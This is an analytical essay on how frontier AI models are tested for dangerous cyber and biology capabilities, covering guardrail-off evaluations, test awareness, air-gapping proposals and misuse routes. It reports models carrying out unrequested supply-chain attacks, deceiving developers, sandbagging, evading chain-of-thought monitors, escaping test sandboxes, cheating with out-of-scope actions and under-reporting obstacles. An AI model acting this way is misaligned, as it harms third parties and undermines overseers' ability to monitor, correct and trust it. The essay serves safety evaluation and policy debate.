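Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four commercial models, using chemistry questions to estimate ability and 39 openly dangerous requests to test the guardrails. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75% for ability, but o1 complied with only 10 to 15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with about half. If an ability score of 60% is too dangerous, OpenAI could offer o1 through its servers but should hold back GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet (55%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (45%) might be safe even as open-weight models. If the limit is 80%,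 all four might be fit for release. Someone has to decide where to set the limit, because more testing will not settle how much ability is too much.

A developer could avoid measuring dangerous capabilities by putting its strictest guardrails on every model, but this would be expensive and would hinder defenders. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse July's attack on its systems, it ran into the guardrails of US frontier models and turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Strict guardrails on the public version also don't protect the copies inside the company, and how securely those are kept should depend on what a thief could do with them.

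With its most recent flagship models, OpenAI based its precautions on measured capabilities. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, the company rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's policy then required safeguards even for internal use, so the company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use and made it pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely. It gave Astra the lower rating of High for biology and chemistry, and found that it fell short of High for improving AI itself. A single estimate of the model's overall power would not have produced these separate ratings.

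### Why forecasts fall short

Forecasts of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities have not been accurate enough to replace testing. Accurate forecasts would make much of the testing of dangerous capabilities unnecessary, without carrying any of its risks.

AISI tracks progress by estimating the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the figure between 4.1 and 5.0. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every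 attempt, so the test could no longer measure its limit.

The Last Ones, an exercise from April 2026, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the other models, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. The average rose by only a little over a third, but a model could now carry out the whole attack by itself.

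Gradual improvement on single steps can look like a jump in the success rate of whole attacks. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attack. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 3% of attempts (0.9<sup>32</sup>). At 96% per step it will finish 27%, and at 98% it will finish 52%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again, so these figures are not estimates for Claude. But a forecaster could predict the reliability of single steps to within a few percentage points and still be badly wrong about how often whole attacks succeed.

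Ten attempts is also a small sample, so a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly produce three successes. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Luck could explain that difference, but the newer version was also the first to complete a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Even results from an earlier version of the same model were therefore an unreliable guide to what the newer one could do.

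A model's measured ability also depends on how much the tester spends on running it. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt at The Last Ones, and results were still improving at that limit. It allowed 2.5 million on the standard tasks behind its trend. AISI has since found that raising these limits changes which tasks a model can solve and how fast frontier models seem to improve. A criminal who spends more than the tester might get the same model to do more.

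Neither exercise included active defenders, so AISI built a harder one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building this network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

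AISI's forecast was less wrong than this suggests, because a misconfigured router let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that nobody was on duty to respond to the attack, and that AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. But GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantages and still failed, so they do not explain the gap between the models. Although several organisations had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, outsiders were still finding out what it could do when AISI published its results on 1 December, about three months after the release.

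Forecasts have been more accurate in parts of biology. When the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested knowledge of human pathogens, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.9% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5%. On OpenAI's test of predicting how well altered viruses would package their genetic material, the two models scored 0.528 and 0.529. A forecast that the new model would match the old one would have been right on both tests, though Astra did improve at rebuilding biological AI models from published papers. The same forecast would have been wrong in cybersecurity. Irregular, whose set-up had featured in several of the summer's accidents, gave both models 226 challenges in breaking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

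A rough forecast can still justify caution, as when OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra once it thought the model *might* reach the Critical level. But a developer that means to sell a model will eventually have to relax some precautions, and a forecast with this much error is a poor basis for choosing which ones.

### Why testers lower the guardrails

OpenAI's biology tests show how refusals distort a score. The company asked GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, and treated 80% as the expert level. Astra answered 38 correctly (63%), but it refused or only partly answered many of the others. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 54 (90%).

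Adjusting the score in this way gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't replace testing an unguarded version. Astra's true score could be anywhere between 63% and 90%, a range that includes the 80% threshold. SecureBio instead leaves out the refused questions. If the 16 added answers account for all the refusals, its method would give Astra about 86%. That assumes the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, but the refused ones may well be harder.

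Testers can sometimes learn a good deal about a model's knowledge and predictive ability with the guardrails on, by using harmless questions that draw on the same knowledge as dangerous ones. Bowen and colleagues had no access to pre-mitigation versions of the commercial models, so they estimated ability with chemistry questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. They checked this approach on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models and found that versions with the refusals trained away scored about as well as the originals. Some of OpenAI's newer biology tests work similarly. In one, a model predicts how mutations affect a human protein, and the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35, against 0.40 for the ordinary version. On a test about coronaviruses entering cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.42.

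Cyberattacks have no such easy substitute, because an attack is a long chain of actions and a filter may interrupt it at any point. AISI therefore ran its July exercise with OpenAI's filters off. OpenAI gave much the same reason in its own account of the accident, so it evidently accepts the method.

AISI's September 2026 finding about GPT-6 Astra came from a test of this kind. Before the model's release, AISI gave it difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. In 29.2% of runs it completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people would install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*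 (2026). Astra invented people to deceive a project's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated that as approval, even where it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions, so 29.2% is not a fixed property of the model. More than three weeks before AISI's post, OpenAI reported in its system card a rate of 60 in 499 runs (12%) for the same kind of test, and only 2 in 500 (0.4%) once AISI had ruled out internet access more explicitly in its instructions. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at that point, so changes to the set-up may explain why its later figure is higher.

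Astra looked more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol in a hacking exercise, which few people would have guessed from OpenAI's other results. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra looked safer in ordinary work. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block the attacks AISI saw, so a test with all of them running might have missed the tendency to attempt them.

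Like the summer's real accidents, these attacks are weak evidence about misuse, especially because the developers Astra deceived were other language models.

### When a model recognises the test

A test is a poor guide to a model's behaviour if the model acts differently when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found signs of this suspicion in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's figure rose to 50.6% when it reasoned at greatest length. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. TheZvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the next version showed more of these signs, and he expects future versions to be aware of tests all the time unless OpenAI changes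 its approach.

When a model can recognise tests, tests of behaviour suffer more than tests of ability. A model that recognises a test of behaviour can behave well for the test, or attack freely because it thinks nothing is real. To hide an ability, it would have to fail on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI found that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, but tested this only by telling the model to underperform. A model that breaks into a network in 12 out of 12 attempts has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. If it fails all 12, testers should be less confident than before that it lacks the ability.

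A model's success on a test can also mislead, because the model may have cheated or recalled a published flaw. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat by taking forbidden or out-of-scope actions to reach its goal. Axios reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated and had to build a second test to check, using flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, and found two previously unknown flaws.

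To catch these faults, testers usually need to read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Apollo had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. In AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. Less access would make such results harder to trust. But access to the reasoning is also becoming somewhat less useful as newer models get better at controlling what they write. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed these instructions only 1.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

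### What developers did with bad results

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case in which tests stopped a release. The company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. OpenAI was also trying to make the model less "lazy" when tasks became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within its limits.

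Scrapping the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra hurt OpenAI somewhat, because it came a day before the company's annual developer conference. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, but the press reports do not identify the tests, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the results were.

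GPT-6.1 Astra supports the access argument less than it first appears to. OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, and did not claim to have found a new dangerous ability. The company could probably have found most of the faults in the model's behavior with the guardrails on. Those faults are a reason to test models before release, but not necessarily in the way that led to the summer's accidents.

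OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI said the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds much like one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also found that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, and adjusted how it handles high-risk requests. TheZvi says this only partly fixed the problem. Without the scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much OpenAI improved the model in those two months.

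Of the bad test results, those on monitoring came closest to changing nothing. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought revealed less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that its alignment had improved. It did extend its monitoring to outside customers' use of tools, at considerable expense, but those monitors rely partly on the model's reasoning, which had become less informative. OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit", but did not state the limit. It also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests was even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

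OpenAI's measurements of dangerous capabilities had more effect, though they did not affect whether it released the model. After rating GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI strengthened its filters, trained the model to refuse more requests from users it had flagged as high-risk, and revised its programme for giving trusted defenders greater access. These were sensible responses, and the company could not have matched them to the danger without measuring it.

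OpenAI still judges its own results. It sets the thresholds, several of which it calls preliminary, and decides when to drop a test for being too easy. For the viral packaging test it chose a threshold of 0.600, and Astra scored below it at 0.528. OpenAI consulted outside experts about its thresholds, and it does learn little from a test that every new model passes. But it also wants to sell the models it is judging, and it is competing hard with Anthropic. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it doesn't always favour its own short-term interests, though one such decision is limited evidence.

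Test results can also help people outside the company, whatever the developer decides. OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser, supervising it but giving it no ideas. After 29 hours it had found unknown flaws and could run its own code outside the browser's protections, although the build it attacked lacked some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It also broke into an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can fix them for everyone. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as obsolete, Engadget reported. These defences help against attackers using any model, including open-weight models with no guardrails.

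### Who needs access, and for which tests

A developer already has access to its own model, so the argument mainly protects its right to keep testing. The case for outside testers also requires showing that the developer cannot be trusted to judge itself or lacks some expertise. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues offered some evidence that developers cannot be trusted to judge themselves when they compared what the leading companies had published. OpenAI had reported results for o1 with and without guardrails. Anthropic had focused on a version with few refusals, Google had covered only the guarded version of Gemini 1.5, and Meta had publicly described its chemical and biological tests for Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence. DeepSeek and Alibaba had given no details of tests with or without guardrails, even though they publish their models' weights, which makes ability without guardrails the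 most important thing to measure.

At that time, outside testers mostly had to use the guarded versions. By September 2026 some had much deeper access, but little time. The table draws on OpenAI's account of the outside tests of GPT-6 Astra.

| Tester | What it examined | Access | Limits on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and tasks | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, with filters off | Main knowledge scores came from a version that still refused some questions |
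| Irregular | Breaking into software, hardware and networks | Isolated environments without public internet | None listed |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version; visible reasoning for two days | Three days in total; frequent signs that the model suspected a test |
| AISI | Unrequested attacks, sabotage and how easily monitors can follow the model | Simulated environments for the tests of behaviour | Too little time for a deeper analysis; no completed test of whether monitors catch the model during long tasks |

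Three days is very short for the most informative tests. The median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. A tester could run many copies at once, but would not have time to find a fault like the misconfigured router, fix it and start again. Short access also makes a reassuring result less convincing than a worrying one, because a model that does nothing dangerous in three days may still do so in a longer test.

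Bowen and colleagues would require companies to give government safety agencies the pre-mitigation versions of their models. The public would learn at least whether a model had crossed certain thresholds, but might not learn more, because further detail might help attackers. They acknowledge that a company may have to create a helpful-only version for this, which adds a security risk, but they think restricted access and good security can control it. AISI's experience in July suggests that this takes more care than they assumed. Still, a government tester can work under strict conditions and has no product to sell.

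None of this shows that every test is necessary. Bowen and colleagues discuss the view that a developer can stop testing once it has one convincing argument for safety, either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that it reliably refuses to use it. They reply that further results would help the developer plan for later models, but a regulator worried about accidents could reasonably ask whether that is useful enough to justify more tests. A test is easiest to justify when its result could change a decision about guardrails, security or release. A first test of a new model's ability to attack a defended network would easily meet that standard, but running ExploitBench on Astra again would not, since the model gets full marks even at its lowest setting.

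The argument is also no reason for developers to oppose a delay before release. Apollo and AISI both said that a lack of time had weakened their conclusions about GPT-6 Astra, and a later release would have given them more time.

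## Whether isolated tests can measure what matters

The most specific restriction on testing now proposed is to keep AI models that can carry out cyberattacks offline until there are safer ways to connect them. Several hundred scientists asked organisations to do this in an open letter published on 13 October 2026. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. The letter had 499 signatures on 19 October, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

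dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems" and "initially default to air gapping". A new international body should set standards for giving models more access than an air gap allows, and should keep a record of containment failures. Organisations would have to report these failures to the body, and the public would eventually learn of them.

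The air gap is therefore a starting point, and much of the body's work would be finding safe ways to relax it. According to InfoCom, the signatories want the permissions of models that stay connected to reflect how poorly anyone can yet predict whether a model's behaviour will cause a security failure. These proposals are not binding, and Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) points out that the letter neither creates the body nor gives it authority over companies.

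The signatories blame the summer's test accidents partly on the testers. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Arab48 reports that one signatory, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, said basic steps such as disconnecting the test environment could have prevented some of them. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), he thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not existential risks from AI, but that view is also a good reason to want better isolation.

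An air gap would help only if it were stricter than the isolation that failed in the summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all meant their tests to be offline. dpa-AFX's definition of air gapping includes "logical" isolation, which relies on software settings, so each company could have claimed to meet it. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* describes a physical separation, which is the only kind that protects against a wrong setting, because it leaves no connection to misconfigure.

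"Initially" could also mean a long time. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, expects in *AISN #78* that making computer security strong enough to contain capable models will take years, and that the models will improve faster than the security. If so, the air gap might remain the default for several generations of models, and any loss of accuracy would affect all of them.

### The argument for a live connection

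Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, argued for more realistic tests in August, seven weeks before the letter. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) quoted him as saying that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others suggested that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet.

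Irregular's misconfigured tests were among those that failed, giving models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI unintended internet access. Testing is also the company's business, so it has a financial interest in which methods others accept. Lahav may still be right, but this is a reason to want measurements that support his claim.

Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, said that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not, and the damage is done". But past accidents are a poor reason to accept more, and technology companies have kept dangerous software in isolated sandboxes for decades.

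AISI had a better reason for running its test online in July. OpenAI explained that AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. The instructions named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI had also isolated the agents from its other infrastructure, but it had no network sandbox between them and the rest of the internet, which surprised Willison. Only the instructions protected outsiders, and some agents ignored them.

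Lahav and the signatories both accept that some models might go online under controlled conditions. Irregular says it is working with other companies on new standards. The signatories want an international body to set such standards, and they want organisations to keep models offline by default until the standards exist. Given how the summer's tests went, it is safer to wait for the standards, as the signatories propose.

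Close monitoring might reduce the need for an air gap, depending on how fast an agent can do damage. OpenAI said in August that it aimed to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. AISI's worst case lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, so an alert that quick could have let staff stop it early. But the malicious package from one of Anthropic's tests reached 15 systems in about an hour, so an alert after 30 minutes might have come too late for some of them.

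### What a copy of a network can show

Isolated copies of real systems work well for testing the technical parts of an attack. A tester can install a program on a machine with no connection and see whether a model can exploit a flaw in it. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke out, tests whether models can produce working attacks on 898 real software flaws, without needing a live victim. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra without public internet access and still found it far ahead of its predecessor. A tester can also build a network with the kinds of software and mistakes that real companies have, and count how many steps of an attack a model completes.

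Isolation can make these tests more accurate by keeping models from looking up the answers. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a sandbox built on AISI's testing framework and copied answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. A model used by a criminal could also search the web, but it would not find ready-made answers for the company it was attacking.

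Tools are harder to provide because a tester can load common hacking tools onto the isolated machines in advance, but has to guess which ones the model will need. A model might fail for lack of a program it could have downloaded in seconds with internet access. OpenAI tried to solve this with a shared server from which agents could install software, and the agents escaped through it. Copying the software once and removing the link is safer, though the copies will slowly go out of date.

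An isolated copy of a network is weakest for testing attacks that involve live services and people who are not expecting them. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes how, in July, one of AISI's agents got past restrictions on GitHub by using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. When somebody publicly questioned its code, the agent edited its earlier messages and considered coming back under a new identity. It also sent files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI had never seen an agent target real people in this way. Someone building a copy of a network beforehand would probably not have thought to include a suspicious bystander or a file-transfer service.

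Once testers know about a behaviour, they can often recreate the conditions for it. AISI used a simulated internet to discover GPT-6 Astra's unrequested supply-chain attacks, one of the most important test results of the year. The test measured whether the model would try to deceive people, but not whether people would believe it, because language models played the software developers and may be more or less gullible than humans.

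A tester could hire people to play the model's targets inside the isolated network. They would know they were in a study and would probably be more suspicious than usual, so the results might understate the danger. Testing on unsuspecting strangers would be more realistic, but it would be wrong to let a model attack them. An ethical tester would have to give up that realism with or without an air gap.

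### Whether the model thinks it is real

The accidents give little support to one possible argument for online tests, that a model only shows its true behaviour when its targets are real. Models on the real internet were sometimes unsure where they were. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that during Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 correctly worked out that it was on the live internet and noted that its actions would be a real attack, but then reasoned its way back to thinking that everything was simulated. AISI is still not certain when its own agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The live connection exposed real people to these models but did not establish how the models behave when they know that the harm is real.

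A convincing simulation might answer that question better. An earlier AISI study placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory, and they could not reliably tell the scenarios from real use, according to a summary by Nexairi Mentis. But the study included Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which are now old, and newer models seem harder to fool, as Apollo's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what its own alignment tests show. An air gap could make tests easier to recognize, since a model may notice that a web page never loads. AISI's simulated internet reduces this problem but takes more work to build.

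Even a realistic simulation covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. The security company Socket makes this point about OpenAI's simulated coding tasks in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but OpenAI's monitor flagged it more often for searching for credentials, and in one case Astra used a credential it had found to read Slack messages. Socket concludes that good results in the tested settings don't establish that Astra will stay within its authority everywhere. Good results from a test on the live internet wouldn't establish this either, because that test would also cover only some situations.

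### How large the loss is

Evaluators can measure the accuracy lost to isolation by giving the same model the same task and budget with and without an internet connection. AISI's July exercise was somewhat similar, but it does not measure this loss because it compared an old simulated network with a new one and gave agents live internet access throughout. Lahav did not quantify the loss in his August remarks, so his argument supports running this comparison more than a general move to online testing.

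A useful comparison of offline and online testing would need many attempts. Suppose a model completes an attack in 30% of attempts offline and 50% online. A tester would need about 93 attempts in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ten attempts in each setting, the tester would usually miss it. If each attempt took as long as the median GPT-6 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy network (42.6 hours), the 186 attempts would add up to about 7,900 hours, although many could run at once.

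A useful third setting would keep the model offline but let it search a large stored copy of the web and its software. If this brought the success rate close to 50%, most of the loss would come from missing tools and information, which testers can supply safely. If it made little difference, live services would probably matter more, and Lahav would have a stronger case.

Until someone has measured the error well, developers could allow for it by treating a score slightly below their danger threshold as if it had crossed the threshold. A model that succeeds offline can do at least that much, but one that fails might only have lacked a tool. This margin would sometimes lead to stricter guardrails than necessary, but it wouldn't put outsiders at risk during the test. It also wouldn't correct for a simulated network that is easier to attack than a real one, as networks without active defenders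 tend to be.

The reporting rule in the letter could supply some of the missing evidence on accidents. Walsh compares it to the study of aviation accidents, from which the whole industry learns. A registry would be most useful if testers also reported how many runs they did and whether those runs had internet access, because the summer's accident rates could not be compared without those details. Even then, the registry could include only failures that somebody noticed. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg that there may be victims nobody knows about.

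### What isolation would cost a small tester

An air gap is easier for a developer to set up than for an outside tester. The developer can put the model and its targets on the same closed network. An outside tester often connects remotely to a model on the developer's servers, so cutting every link would cut off the model too. The tester would then need either a copy of the weights and expensive hardware to run the model, or a place to work in the developer's building. Keeping a copy elsewhere increases the risk of theft, and working on site makes the tester more dependent on the developer.

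A cheaper compromise is to isolate only the machines that carry out the model's commands and leave a narrow channel for text between them and the model. This falls short of a full air gap, and someone could still misconfigure the channel. But the channel would be much easier to check than a general internet connection, and a small company could probably afford this setup.

Building realistic targets may take more resources than isolating the tests. AISI, which has government backing, took five months to build Zero Energy. A small tester that gets three days with a model cannot build anything similar in that time, though it could reuse a network built earlier. Governments or the proposed international body could share their networks. Without such help, a strict rule might leave outside testing to a few institutes and large contractors. That would be a drawback, because one contractor's mistake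 already seems to have caused accidents at several developers.

Accidents in online tests also burden the testers. After the one in July, AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models. SecurityBrief UK reported that it also worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify affected users. AISI is now tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and redesigning its tests so that containment does not depend on how the model behaves. These changes suggest that AISI still sees some use for live internet access, but no longer wants it to be routine.

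### Whether isolation could push misuse elsewhere

If a rule required tests to be air-gapped, people who want to misuse a commercial model would still have the same accounts and face the same guardrails, so they would have no new reason to switch to a less-guarded model. The rule would mainly prevent accidents, and perhaps some thefts from test machines.

Some accidents could shift to contractors abroad. A developer that wanted online tests could hire a contractor in a country that ignored the standard, and the contractor's sandbox might be worse. A developer could prevent this by holding its contractors to the same standard.

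Misuse could increase if isolated tests missed a dangerous ability and the developer released the model with guardrails that were too weak. This misuse would involve the careful developer's own model, so it would not be a shift to less-guarded actors. A safety margin in the thresholds would reduce the risk. A gradual release to trusted partners would also help, because their use of the model online could reveal what the tests had missed.

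The first recommendation would apply the air gap to organisations that deploy cyber-capable models as well as those that test them. Taken literally, it would stop customers from using these models over the internet, which is how most people reach them, and give both defenders and criminals a reason to turn to open-weight models. The signatories probably don't intend this, since they also discuss what connected models should be allowed to do. But a legislator who turned the recommendation into law would have to say whether "deploying" includes selling access to the public.

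## Who can misuse AI without relying on a guarded developer

Some critics say guardrails only stop people who were never very dangerous, because a serious attacker will use a system without them. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences Amodei has proposed fail for open models, since "bad actors have access by default". The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, expects some actors to get access to frontier cyber models anyway, or to "do significant RL training on open weight models" (RL, or reinforcement learning, trains a model by rewarding successful attempts). He still wants strong common rules for the companies that build frontier models, and a joint international body to judge whether a model is safe enough.

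The simplest version of the claim is that malicious actors build their own systems. This is mostly false if building means training a model from scratch, but much more plausible if it includes altering a model that someone else has published. An attacker could also steal or copy a closed model, or bypass a commercial model's guardrails.

| Route | Main cost | Skill needed | Known harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
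| Train a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars | A large specialist team | None known by a criminal group |
| Alter an open-weight model | Hardware to run it; the download is free | Little, because others publish altered versions | Hacking; child sexual abuse images |
| Steal or copy a closed model | Unknown for theft; a large training bill for copying | That of a capable state or an AI company | No known attack with stolen frontier weights |
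| Get past a commercial model's guardrails | A subscription or a fee for use | Often no more than a plausible story | Espionage; theft of passwords and data |

### Training a model from scratch

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That is 50 times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that during real training. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and the developer wants to finish in 100 days, the cost of training grows as follows.

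| Operations in the training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | $14 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | $140 million |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 145,000 | $700 million |

These figures are rough. Newer chips are faster, but newer frontier models probably need more computing. The rental cost excludes failed runs, data and salaries, and very few companies could supply 145,000 chips to one customer. Buying the chips at about $30,000 each would cost more than $4 billion. States and large firms can afford this, but a criminal gang almost certainly cannot, and it would struggle to hide a project of that size.

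Training a model somewhat behind the frontier costs much less than training one at the frontier. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model used 2,048 chips and cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A rich criminal group could afford that, but it would also need a team able to repeat DeepSeek's work, and it would probably end up with a worse model than those it can download for free.

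Criminals sell AI products that they describe as their own. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes one whose creator claims to have built its language models himself and to run them on his own servers. Earlier products such as WormGPT and EvilGPT relied on jailbreaks of existing models. Xanthorox's creator also sells it, so he has an incentive to tell customers that no outside company can see what they type. Even if his claim is true, a custom model can be small and far less capable than frontier models.

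### Altering an open-weight model

A person who has a model's weights can remove its guardrails. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) told the US Commerce Department that this cost very little, and that nobody could recall the weights afterwards. Developers have since tried to make the guardrails harder to remove. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says that choosing the training data more carefully makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering. Even so, the obstacle is small, because current techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining.

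Most attackers don't need to alter a model themselves, because unguarded ones are very easy to get. ThreatDown, a security company, found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered", which together had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Those downloads don't measure misuse, because researchers and writers also use these models, and one person or automated system may download many of them.

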